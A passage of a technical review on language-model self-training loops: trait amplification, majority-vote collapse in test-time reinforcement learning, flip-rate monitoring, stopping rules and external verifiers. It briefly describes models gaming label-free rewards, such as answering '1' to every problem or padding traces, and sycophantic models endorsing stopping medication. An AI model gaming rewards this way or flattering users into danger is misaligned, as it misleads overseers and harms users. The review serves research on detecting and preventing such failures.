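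If training continues from the latest weights, the gap starts at g and becomes (1 + k)·g. If training restarts from the initial weights, the gap starts at zero and becomes k·g. With k = 0.5, the gap grows by half each round in the first case and halves each round in the second. Suppose the initial model shows the trait in 5% of answers and the seeded model shows it in 12.5%.

| Rounds | Continue | Restart |
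|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 19% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | 60% | 6% |
| 4 | 89% | 5% |

A restart protects the model only if k is below 1, so strong enough training could amplify a trait even with restarts. DPO's usual penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't prevent the growth either. Roe and colleagues used the latest checkpoint as the reference, so the penalty slowed each round but did not limit the total change.

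With imitation, the model has no rejected answers to move away from. A restarted model usually recovers only part of the gap, and at most about all of it. A model that continues training already has the level of the trait that its own outputs would teach. This account leaves out chance and treats the trait as a single number, but it matches all four combinations in the table.

### Loss of coherence

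Roe and colleagues describe loss of coherence as a natural deterrent to amplification, because a model that writes nonsense is easy to notice. One "lucky" model reached nearly the maximum trait score after imitation training, but its answers became mostly strings of lucky emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies or echoed the question. In document training, misaligned answers stayed roughly grammatical but became short and repetitive.

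The deterrent is weaker than these examples suggest. Models with amplified sycophancy repeated stock praise but stayed fluent while endorsing dangerous plans, such as stopping medication. With continued DPO, coherence scores often stayed high as traits grew stronger. In one such case, the average sentence became much shorter by round 4, so tracking simple text features like sentence length would have caught a change that the coherence score largely missed. The variety of likely next words rose at first, so watching for a drop in variety would not have given an early warning.

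These results come from open-ended answers, many of them to personal dilemmas, rather than reasoning traces. The imitation experiments had no correctness filter, and the main DPO results come from one 4-billion-parameter model. The seeded traits faded because the initial model mostly lacked them and training moved the model back toward its initial preferences. In a self-training loop, the most concerning biases are those the initial model already has, and the same process should preserve them or bring them back.

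### Biases that grew without preference training

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own political articles and found that its right-leaning bias grew. They tried three remedies for model collapse, the general decline in quality that can follow such training. The bias still grew when collapse was under control, and different groups of neurons seemed to cause the two problems.

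An early version of the study describes the human-written data as 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The first fine-tuning used these articles, and later rounds used synthetic ones. Before any fine-tuning, a classifier had labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's own articles as right-leaning, 47.9% as centrist and only about 5% as left-leaning. The early version reports that the right-leaning share rose significantly after the second synthetic round with all three text-generation methods.

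The theory of iterated learning offers an explanation. Training on the balanced articles moved GPT-2 away from its original leaning, and once those articles were gone, each round could move it back. A rise to about 47% would be an increase over the balanced data, but would only return GPT-2 to where it began. Any further rise would need another cause, such as a generation method that favours the most likely text. A simulation in the early version supports the idea that the prior has to act in every round, since the bias grew over ten rounds when a biased prior weighted each fit, but not when each fit depended on the data alone.

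The first version of the paper reported that two of the remedies curbed the bias, whereas the published version reports that the bias persisted. This discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the details.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) supports this. It measured the gap between how well a model recognised men's and women's occupations from short biographies. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points when the model was repeatedly trained on human-written text, but generally widened with synthetic text, to between 14 and 20 points depending on the set-up. It began to widen before scores on a general knowledge test fell much, so those scores wouldn't have revealed the change early on.

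### How far one distinction explains the results

One possible rule is that copying alone preserves or weakens a trait, and only repeated selection with the weights carried forward strengthens it. Most of Roe and colleagues' experiments fit this rule. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also supports it, finding that hidden traits mostly fade or hold steady without a filter that favours them. Results on reasoning fit too. Reinforcement learning with a majority vote repeatedly selects the same answers and keeps the weights, and it can drive a model to near-complete agreement. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a loop that restarted instead of carrying the weights forward shifted the model's format only mildly. OpenAI's goblins also spread through a reward that favoured them, although reused outputs may have added to the effect.

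Other results don't fit this pattern. *Self-Taught Evaluators* restarted training every round, yet selection kept improving the judge for several rounds. Restarting therefore limits how much the effects of selection can build up, but doesn't eliminate the buildup. Growth also occurred without explicit selection in the studies of GPT-2's politics, the gender gap and regular verbs, and in a few of Roe and colleagues' imitation runs.

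The rule works better with two changes. First, it should cover anything that repeatedly pushes the model in the same direction, not only a filter or reward. Sampling at a low temperature does this, and so does a starting model whose own preferences return each time the loop restarts. Second, the rule should specify the baseline for measuring growth, because a bias can grow compared with the first round's data and still be no stronger than it was in the starting model.

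Even this version doesn't explain why hopelessness grew so often from particular seeded models, or why the gender gap widened as far as it did. No experiment has yet combined reasoning traces, a correctness filter and both choices of weights while tracking a bias that the starting model already had.

### Choosing for a reasoning loop

For a loop that fine-tunes on filtered traces, restarting from the original model each round is the better default. It removes changes that the kept traces don't pass on, and STaR and *Self-Taught Evaluators* both show that accuracy can still rise. Each round then needs enough traces for the model to relearn everything from earlier rounds. A small dataset is risky, because traits became erratic in Roe and colleagues' smallest datasets and weak signals disappear first in Wu, Yang and Sun's theory. Rare but useful methods may need extra examples for the model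 to retain them.

Restarting doesn't remove a bias that the starting model already has. If that model favours a wrong method, every restart brings the preference back, and only the filter or the data can counteract it.

For preference training, which models wrote the answers in each pair matters as much as which weights are trained. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, the preferred and rejected answers came from different models, so DPO rewarded everything that distinguished the latest model's answers. Pairing a correct trace with an incorrect one from the same model on the same problem avoids most of this. The two traces can still differ in style, but style affects training consistently only if it correlates with correctness. Pairing traces from different rounds could bring the problem back, since later models usually write more of the correct traces.

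Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of consecutive rounds if preference training continues from the latest weights. One way to keep some of the gains is to generate a large set of traces with the latest model, filter them, and fine-tune the starting model on those that pass. The same can be done after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, although this may lose some accuracy.

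A small experiment can show whether continuing from the previous round's weights is causing a problem. Two copies of the loop use the same problems, filter and number of traces, but one restarts from the original weights each round and the other continues from the latest ones. After three or four rounds, both models answer a fixed set of new problems. If a habit has grown only in the copy that continued, it is probably carrying over through the weights. If it has grown in both, the cause is more likely to be the filter, the sampling settings or the starting model, and restarting won't solve it.

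## Deciding when to stop

Signs of convergence in a majority-vote run are a poor guide to when to stop, because they mainly reflect how often the model's answers agree. The reward rises and levels off, more of the traces agree, and the pseudo-labels stop changing, but these are nearly the same measurement. Each trace gets a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer, so the average reward is the average share of traces that agree, and when that share is large, the majority answer rarely changes. A model can get the maximum reward by answering "1" to every problem as well as by solving them all.

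*JURY-RL* (2026) explains that agreement also becomes harder to undo as it grows. If 16 of 32 traces share an answer, GRPO gives each of them a weight of +1 and each of the others −1. If 31 agree, they get +0.18 each and the last trace gets −5.57, even if it is the only correct one. If all 32 agree, the model learns nothing from the problem. A flat reward near 1 therefore shows that the loop has little left to learn from, but not whether the answers are right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model's own samples generally can't settle that.

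### Long runs that improved and then failed

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on the roughly 17,400 problems of DAPO and tested it on three competition sets it had not trained on. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a run rewarded using the true answers. It peaked at roughly twice its starting level after about 400 to 600 steps, when the model had seen only about half of the problems. Then it fell, while the run with true answers kept improving slowly.

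The model failed abruptly. Its reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped just as its accuracy began to fall. After 1,200 steps, it responded to any problem with a few unrelated words and the answer "1".

The same model lasted longer on other training sets:

| Training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|
| DAPO, about 17,400 | peaked at 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed |
| MATH, 12,000 | kept pace with true answers, but collapsed when training went beyond two passes |
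| AIME 1983–2023, 919 | no collapse in ten passes |
| easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 | no collapse in three passes |
| AIME 2024, 30 | answers settled and accuracy stayed high |

The last two rows show that the reward can be high without the model collapsing. On the easiest third of DAPO, the reward quickly came close to 1 and settled at around 0.9, while accuracy held up. On AIME 2024, the model ended up giving the same answer to a problem almost every time, as the collapsed model did, but its answers still differed between problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that these runs had too little left to learn from to push the model into giving every problem the same answer, but that more training on the easy problems could still lead to collapse.

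He et al. tried to prevent the decline by tuning the training settings. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates did the most harm. Most of those updates relied on traces and rewards from an older version of the model, and the model being trained collapsed within 20 steps. One update per batch was the most stable. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 delayed the decline but lowered the peak. When they combined all the settings that had helped, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through DAPO.

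A step count from one study is a poor guide for another. Both teams usually generated 512 traces per step, but Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems with 32 traces each, while He and colleagues used 64 problems with 8 traces each. At those settings, 600 steps in the first study cover 9,600 problems, counting repeats, and 1,000 steps in the second cover 64,000.

The variety of the model's word choices isn't a dependable warning either. It fell faster in He and colleagues' majority-vote run than in their run with true answers, but it was very high in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, because the words before the shared answer were almost random. A sudden change in either direction is a reason to read some traces.

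### Failure signs for five rewards

He and colleagues also compared five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each one. The runs failed in three ways.

| Reward | Traces that earn the most | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| majority vote | those with the most frequent answer | accuracy declined slowly |
| self-certainty | those where the model's next-token probabilities are far from even | accuracy declined slowly |
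| probability | those whose token probabilities have the largest product | responses became too short |
| trajectory-level entropy | those with the highest average log-probability per token | text became repetitive |
| token-level entropy | those where the model is least uncertain per token, on average | text became repetitive |

The probability reward favours short responses because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token response gets a reward of 0.12 and a 200-token response gets less than a billionth. Reasoning steps therefore lower the reward even when they are correct.

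Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but rewards padding. Suppose a 100-token trace has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model adds 100 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with a log-probability of −0.01, the average rises to about −0.26, so the trace gets a higher reward without containing any more reasoning.

For these rewards, response length and the share of repeated phrases are worth tracking from the first step. Shorter responses aren't always a bad sign, since Zuo and colleagues' model became briefer and more accurate under TTRL. With majority voting and self-certainty, the text may show no such signs of trouble, so a slow decline is easy to miss without some known answers to check against. Training with self-certainty was unusually stable in the tuning experiments, but the model improved little, so a stable run may not be useful.

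### What averages hide

Average accuracy can hide declines on individual problems, as Lin and colleagues found with TTRL. They classed 21.6% of problems as "degraded" and 0.7% as "learned", and they describe the damage as irreversible.

The paper's appendix defines its categories by comparing average accuracy at the first three checkpoints with average accuracy at the last five:

| Category | Early accuracy | Late accuracy |
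|---|---|---|
| stable always right | at least 70% | at least 60% |
| learned | under 15% | at least 50% |
| degraded | at least 50% | more than 20 points below early accuracy |

If the model's accuracy on a problem falls from 95% to 70%, the problem counts as degraded even though the model still usually solves it. The problem also meets the definition of "stable always right", so the two categories overlap, although the appendix calls them mutually exclusive.

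The definition of "learned" is much stricter. A problem on which accuracy rises from 20% to 90% doesn't count as learned and is classed as showing no significant change. Anything the model learns before the early checkpoints counts as initial ability. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, yet only 0.4% of the problems counted as learned. The ratio of 31 to 1 therefore exaggerates the harm relative to the benefit.

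Some of the damage was severe, however. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost an average of 63 percentage points on the MATH-500 problems where it degraded. Among problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the final third of training.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the model's reported accuracy of 52.1% after training. The categories' definitions and average changes allow a total accuracy of at most about 31% late in training. The discrepancy may arise because the reported accuracy comes from the best checkpoint and the categories from the last ones. If so, stopping earlier would have avoided some of the damage.

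### Flip rate and match rate

Lin and colleagues propose two measurements that need no answer key. The **match rate** of a problem is the share of its traces that give the majority answer. The paper also uses the term in other senses, including the share of problems whose majority answer is correct, which does require a key. The **flip rate** of a problem is the share of recent votes (the last five, in the paper) in which the majority answer changed from the previous vote. For a whole set, the flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changed in the latest vote.

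Here is an invented problem whose correct answer is 12, with 32 traces per vote. Its main rival is the wrong answer 18.

| Vote | Majority answer | Match rate | Flip rate over five votes | Traces answering 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 34% | – | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 38% | – | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 38% | – | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 41% | – | 13 |
| 5 | 18 | 44% | – | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 50% | 0.6 | 10 |
| 7 | 18 | 59% | 0.6 | 8 |
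| 8 | 18 | 72% | 0.4 | 5 |
| 9 | 18 | 84% | 0.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 18 | 94% | 0.0 | 1 |

The majority answer changes at votes 3, 4 and 5, so the flip rate at vote 6 is 3/5. It then falls to zero as those changes drop out of the five-vote window. When the flip rate falls while the match rate rises, one answer is taking over. By vote 10, the correct answer has almost disappeared from the samples.

If the correct answer were 18, the match rates and flip rates would be the same, but the table would show a model learning to solve the problem. Only the last column would change, and filling it in requires knowing the correct answer. The flip rate can therefore show when a problem needs attention, but not whether the model is settling on the right answer.

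In Lin and colleagues' runs, the flip rate peaked and fell before accuracy visibly dropped. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it collapsed. The correct answer remained competitive for about the first third of training on MATH-500, and for less time on the harder AIME problems.

One practical weakness of the measurement is that it gives no warning when the model is confidently wrong about a problem from the start, because the majority answer never changes.

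The flip rate also includes sampling noise. Suppose a model that isn't being trained gives one answer 45% of the time and another 35%. With 8 traces per vote, the majority answer still changes in about 47% of votes, and with 64 traces in about 30%. A flip rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rate for repeated votes from an unchanged model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* makes this comparison for problems outside the training set. During training on other problems, wrong majorities became right about three times as often as they would have from resampling alone, so a wrong majority is not always permanent, at least when the model isn't training on that problem.

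The third weakness is that the flip rate requires repeated votes on the same problem. Lin and colleagues trained on MATH-500 for 30 passes, so each problem got many votes. In a single pass through DAPO, each problem gets only one vote, so there are no flips to count. To measure the flip rate, a run on a large dataset would need to revisit a fixed sample of problems regularly.

### Three ways to intervene

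Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate and match rate to change how the model trains on individual problems. It combines three interventions, which the problem above can illustrate.

**Scaling the reward** reduces the influence of contested problems. The method multiplies a problem's reward by 1 − 0.5 × flip rate, and by a further 0.7 if the match rate is above 60% while the flip rate is above 0.3. The multiplier is 0.7 at vote 6 and 0.56 at vote 8, which limits the damage while the vote is contested, but it returns to 1 at vote 10, once the wrong answer has won. The multiplier has to be applied after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division would otherwise cancel it.

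**Preserving minority answers** gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least 8 of the 32 traces, as long as the flip rate is above 0.3. The correct answer qualifies at votes 6 and 7 but has too few traces by vote 8. A second popular wrong answer would receive the same reward.

**Skipping updates** applies to problems that were once contested and now seem settled. When a problem's match rate averages more than 50% over five votes, the method skips it 70% of the time, though it never skips more than a quarter of the problems at once. In the example, skipping begins at vote 8, when the answer 18 already leads by 23 traces to 5. Skipping slows the loss of the correct answer but does not bring it back.

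Lin and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary TTRL and two other methods, SCOPE and CoVerRL. SCOPE weights votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, and CoVerRL trains the model to check answers as well as write them. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
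| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 27.6% | **29.6%** | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 42.0% | **45.5%** |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 59.5% | **59.7%** |

TTRL-Guard beat ordinary TTRL on all three models, but SCOPE did slightly better than TTRL-Guard on Llama, the model with the most degraded problems. The gap was larger on MATH-500, where SCOPE scored 61.7% and TTRL-Guard scored 57.3%. TTRL-Guard's clearest gain was on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Much of it came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% with TTRL to 24.1%. That test has only 30 problems, so the rise is equivalent to two or three problems.

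The effect on individual problems was greater. For Llama on MATH-500, the share of problems that degraded, counting milder declines as well as marked ones, fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 15.8% to 5.4%, although average accuracy rose by only one point.

The method increases the time per step by 3.8% for Llama but reduces it by 29.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because skipped problems need no update. Choosing the settings is the greater difficulty. Lin and colleagues warn that the settings may need retuning for each dataset, and judging whether new settings are better requires some answers known to be correct.

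### Comparing stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed amount of training. The other rules require more measurement but respond to what happens during the run.

| Rule | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| fixed number of rounds or steps | nothing | a model that fails sooner than expected |
| accuracy on labelled held-out problems | a few hundred answers and regular sampling | damage to kinds of problem not in the set |
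| distance from the starting model | scoring traces with a second copy of the model | a change confined to the final answer |
| flip rate | repeated votes on the same problems | problems that are confidently wrong from the start |
| pausing single problems | records for each problem and several settings | harm that comes from training on other problems |

**A fixed limit** is useful as a backstop because gains tend to come early. In Wu, Li and Liu's loops with an answer key, accuracy usually levelled off after four or five rounds. But no single limit suits every model. In the trial runs for the Model Collapse Step, seven models failed after 14 to 195 steps. Forecasts from the starting model, like those in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, aren't yet reliable enough to base a limit on.

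**Accuracy on a labelled held-out set** is the only stopping criterion here that measures correctness directly. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO (about 174 problems) and stopped where accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was then close to its best, because it peaked at about the same step on every set. All the sets were competition mathematics, so a held-out set of such problems may not give the right stopping point for other subjects.

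**Distance from the starting model** is best used as an alarm for sudden changes. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, it jumped as accuracy fell, which helps detect a collapse but is too late to prevent one. A fixed threshold is hard to choose because useful learning also changes the model. Averaging the distance over a trace can also miss a change in the one or two tokens that state the answer, as Ye and colleagues' experiment showed, so those tokens need a separate measurement.

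**Pausing single problems** lets the rest of the run continue. *What If Consensus Lies?* describes a milder version that withholds positive rewards when the vote is scattered or close but still trains the model to avoid answers that are probably wrong. But pausing has a limited effect in large batches, because most of the change in a model's answers to a problem comes from training on the other problems in the batch. Lin and colleagues used batches of 8, where each problem has more influence, so their results may not carry over to larger batches.

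### A worked example of a stopping rule

The following rule combines a labelled set with alarms that are easier to run. Its numbers are illustrative, and no experiment has tested them together. The rule is for a reinforcement learning run with 512 traces per step and 200 labelled problems that the model never trains on.

1. Every 100 steps, save the weights and measure accuracy on the labelled problems with 8 traces each.
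2. Stop when two checks in a row are at least 4 points below the best so far, or after 1,000 steps.
3. Between checks, stop and read some traces if the average length halves or doubles, if one final answer triples its share across all problems, or if the distance from the starting model grows more in 10 steps than in the previous 100.
4. Keep the weights from the best check, which may not be the latest.

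Each check takes 1,600 traces, about 3% of the 51,200 used for training since the last one. An invented run might look like this:

| Step | Majority-vote reward | Held-out accuracy | Points below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 40% | – |
| 100 | 0.60 | 48% | – |
| 200 | 0.69 | 53% | – |
| 300 | 0.75 | 55% | – |
| 400 | 0.80 | 56% | – |
| 500 | 0.84 | 54% | 2 |
| 600 | 0.89 | 51% | 5 |
| 700 | 0.97 | 43% | 13 |

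The rule stops the run at step 700 and keeps the weights from step 400. Someone choosing by reward would have kept the weights from step 700, which are 13 points worse. Waiting for a second low score wastes some computing time but doesn't lower accuracy, because the better weights are already saved.

The 4-point margin allows for noise. If a problem's measured accuracy typically changes by about 30 points between checks, the average change over 200 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. The best of several noisy scores tends to be slightly too high, so the final accuracy should be measured on a separate set of problems.

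The labelled problems can also show whether the model has got worse on some problems while its average accuracy has risen. Suppose the starting model's majority answer is right on 110 of the 200, and the step-400 model's is wrong on 15 of those. Some of these changes will be due to chance, which a second majority vote from the starting model can estimate. If that second vote is wrong on only 4 of the 110, training has probably made the model fail about 11 problems it used to get right, even though its average accuracy is at its highest. Whether the gains on other problems justify that loss depends on which problems it now fails, and an earlier checkpoint may be the better choice.

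A loop that fine-tunes on a whole dataset each round can use the same check after every round, with a limit of about five rounds instead of 1,000 steps.

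## Adding checks from outside the model

A stopping rule can preserve a loop's best weights, but it can't correct a confident majority vote for a wrong answer. Without outside information, there is no way to tell such a majority from a correct one, even with more votes.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a general limit on rules that choose an answer using only the model's answers. A model might write the same mix of answers in two situations, even though the correct answer is 18 in one and 12 in the other. Such a rule must pick each answer with the same probability in both situations. Its chances of picking 18 and 12 add up to at most 1, so it can't be right more than half the time in both, however many samples it uses.

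The proof doesn't rule out using clues that are often right, such as the model's confidence, or information from outside the samples. In a comment on harsimony's *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022), the blogger Gwern suggested asking of any such loop, "where is new information coming from?" A program that plays Go against itself gets new information from the rules of the game, which determine who won. Gwern argued that a majority vote adds no new information and can only bring out what the model already knows, which works only once. This somewhat understates what voting can do, since Zuo and colleagues' models ended up scoring well above their own initial majority votes. But Gwern's question is still a good way to sort the remedies.

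### Slowing the feedback without new information

**Fixed pseudo-labels** are the simplest remedy. Before training, Shafayat and colleagues took a majority vote over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to each training problem. They stored the winning answers and rewarded traces for matching them. Training was much more stable than when votes were retaken during training, and accuracy was about the same.

Stored labels remove the reward for giving one answer to everything, because a model that always answers "1" earns a reward only where the first vote was "1". But every mistake in the first vote stays in the training set, even after the model has improved enough that a new vote would correct it. Stored labels don't guarantee stability either, since accuracy fell to zero in He and colleagues' run with fixed votes.

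**Masking the answer** still uses fresh votes but changes which tokens they affect. In outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), a method from Ye and colleagues, the answers still determine each trace's reward, but the update skips the tokens that state the answer and applies only to the reasoning and formatting around them. A popular answer such as "1" can still earn a reward, but that reward no longer makes "1" itself more likely on other problems.

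OM-GRPO also replaces the 0-or-1 reward with the answer's share of the votes. To estimate that share better, it shows the model each ordered pair of its eight traces and asks for a short final answer. This adds 56 answers to the original eight without generating any new long traces. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 MATH problems.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO without the mask | OM-GRPO | True answers |
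|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The gains over majority voting look modest partly because Ye and colleagues scored any baseline that later collapsed at its best checkpoint. Without the mask, the collapse returned. With a partial mask, training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, declined gradually at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. Drawing 64 full traces per problem instead of comparing eight took 3.6 times as long and gave a slightly lower average.

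Masking also preserved some variety. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 49.4% of the AMC test problems within eight attempts. After training on those same problems, it solved 41.0% with masking and 31.3% with majority voting alone. But the reward still comes from the vote, so training reinforces the reasoning behind a popular wrong answer.

**Weighing how traces support one another** can sometimes overturn a wrong majority answer. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) connects two traces only if they give the same answer. The connection is stronger when the traces have similar wording and when the model gave their tokens high probabilities. It then searches for the group of traces most strongly connected to one another, uses that group's answer as the pseudo-label, and gives the highest rewards to the traces most strongly connected to the group.

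The search starts with equal weight on every trace, so larger groups have a head start. If n correct traces have connections of strength c, and a larger group of m traces shares a wrong answer with connections of strength w, the correct group wins only if

c > w · (m − 1)/(n − 1).

With 8 correct traces against 24 wrong ones, the correct group's connections must be about 3.3 times as strong as the wrong group's. Under the paper's settings, similar wording can make one group's connections at most 1.8 times as strong as another's, so the rest must come from confidence. With the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon measured, the required factor drops from 3.3 to just under 1. If the wrong traces were more confident by the same margin, it would rise to about 11, so the method fails on the problems where the model is most confident in a wrong answer.

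Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Its largest advantage was 7.5 points, on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it scored only 28.7% there, and guessing would score 25%. With Qwen3-8B on the same test, majority voting scored 42.0% and CoRE 37.4%. CoRE showed a clearer benefit in speed, reaching majority voting's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps in three comparisons.

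CoRE may also worsen the other two kinds of bias. A trace that reaches the chosen answer by an unusual method shares less wording with the other traces, so it receives a lower reward than a conventional one.

### Correctors trained on a few known answers

A small set of known answers adds information that voting cannot. Shen and colleagues first examined the wrong rewards in an ordinary TTRL run, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. In the last 15 updates, 5.8% of the rewards were wrong. Of these errors, 82% were false positives, or rewards for wrong answers, and the rest were false negatives, or correct answers that got no reward. Reward accuracy was slightly lower at the end of the run than at the start, so the loop was not correcting its own rewards.

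Shen and colleagues' method, TRUER, adds a second model, called a rectifier, that reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores the solution from 0 to 9. The rectifier is trained on questions that have known answers and are not among the problems in the loop. In one such set of 3,648 solutions, only 440 had wrong answers that won the vote, and only 153 had correct answers that lost. If every solution counted equally in training, the rectifier could do well by learning to treat popular answers as correct. The researchers therefore gave each correct answer that lost about 32 times as much weight as a correct answer that won, and each wrong answer that won about 11 times as much.

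During the loop, the rectifier checks one solution that gives the most frequent answer. If it rejects that solution, it checks one that gives the second most frequent answer. If it accepts neither, no trace for that problem earns a reward. In the earlier example, where 18 traces share a wrong answer and 10 are right, the 10 correct traces would earn a reward if the rectifier rejected the first answer and accepted the second.

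On the same 92,160 responses, the rectifier made 3,365 reward errors and majority voting made 5,100. The rectifier produced 73% fewer false positives but more false negatives. The net reduction in errors was enough to improve training. On AMC 2023, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 60.0% over three runs when trained with the rectifier, 55.4% with majority voting and 64.7% with true answers. The rectifier for that experiment needed the answers to only 30 questions from the following year's competition.

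It also helped models keep rare correct answers. After training on MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 86.0% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 67.0% after majority voting and 91.6% after training with true answers.

The labels matter more than having a second model. In one test, the rectifier accepted 52% of wrong answers before training and 18% afterwards. It may still make the same mistakes as the model in the loop, particularly when both started as the same model, as in one of the AMC experiments. Known answers can correct a shared misconception only if it shows up in the labelled questions. Verifiers that learn from majority answers, like the one in CoVerRL, lack that correction and can inherit the vote's errors. A separate learned judge can also fail. Ye and colleagues found that training collapsed quickly when a separately trained model scored the reasoning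 steps.

Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a verifier to choose traces for fine-tuning in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*. They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 200 mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempted these problems, and they trained a second copy of it, the verifier, to predict which solutions had reached the right answer. The verifier then judged solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems, and they kept the 2,911 it approved with the most confidence.

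| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled problems and 2,911 selected solutions | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

The selected solutions appear to have helped nearly as much as 2,800 extra labels. But the test had only 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers also used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training, so they used 700 labels in total.

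The verifier and the generating model started from the same weights, so they are likely to miss the same errors. Keeping only the solutions the verifier approves with the most confidence removes those it is less confident in, but not mistakes that both models treat as correct. The verifier's labels were also based only on final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer by a lucky guess counted as good.

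### Checks by computation

A computer program can calculate 17 × 24 without the model's biases. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses programs to weight the votes in TTRL. A verifier model turns each reasoning trace into a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and the trace passes if the program's result matches the trace's answer. In the main experiments, a trace that passes gets five votes and any other trace gets one. Training then continues as in TTRL.

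This method beat ordinary TTRL in all 15 comparisons, though mostly by a few points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Running the code accounted for about half of the AIME gain, since a verifier that only read the traces reached 18.3%. With 16 traces per problem, the method scored 20.0% on AIME and used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64 traces.

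The verifier was not very accurate. Only 39% of the traces it passed were correct, and it failed about half of all correct traces. These figures imply that it passed 52% of correct traces and about 21% of wrong ones. If a pass counts as five votes and a fail as one, a correct trace averages about 3.1 votes and a wrong one about 1.8. A correct minority can therefore usually win against a group up to about 1.7 times its size, but it has no realistic chance at 29 to 1. Discarding every trace that fails works less well, because it throws away half of the correct ones.

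The check also changed fewer majority answers on hard problems, where wrong majorities are most common. It changed 12.9% of majority answers on MATH-500 but only 5.4% on AIME. One likely reason is that a program written from a trace can repeat the trace's misunderstanding. If the trace uses the wrong formula, the program can use it too, and running it in Python won't reveal the mistake.

Tasks with a complete formal description suit this approach better. The paper also tested it on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, and the program Z3 checked whether they were consistent. Ordinary TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the version with Z3 raised it to 78.5%.

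In programming tasks, running the code can supply the whole reward. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes Absolute Zero, in which one model invents coding tasks and solves them while a code executor checks the results. The model's mathematical reasoning improved too, although it trained only on code. A proof checker can play the same role in mathematics. These checks guarantee only what someone has formally specified, so a program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong, and a valid proof can prove a statement that differs from the original question.

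Checking the steps as well as the answer may also help keep a model's outputs varied. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) used an algebra program to check the arithmetic in each trace. This took about ten minutes of processor time per round. The paper measured repetitiveness with Self-BLEU, which rises as a model's outputs share more wording. Without a filter, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.64. It reached about 0.40 with an answer key or majority voting, and was 0.35 in round 5 with the arithmetic check.

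### When the model checks itself

A model's judgement of its own work can support a long training run if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 by writing 3 × 7 + 5. Finding an expression takes search, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these problems. Each model wrote expressions, judged them in response to a second prompt, and earned a reward for every expression it approved.

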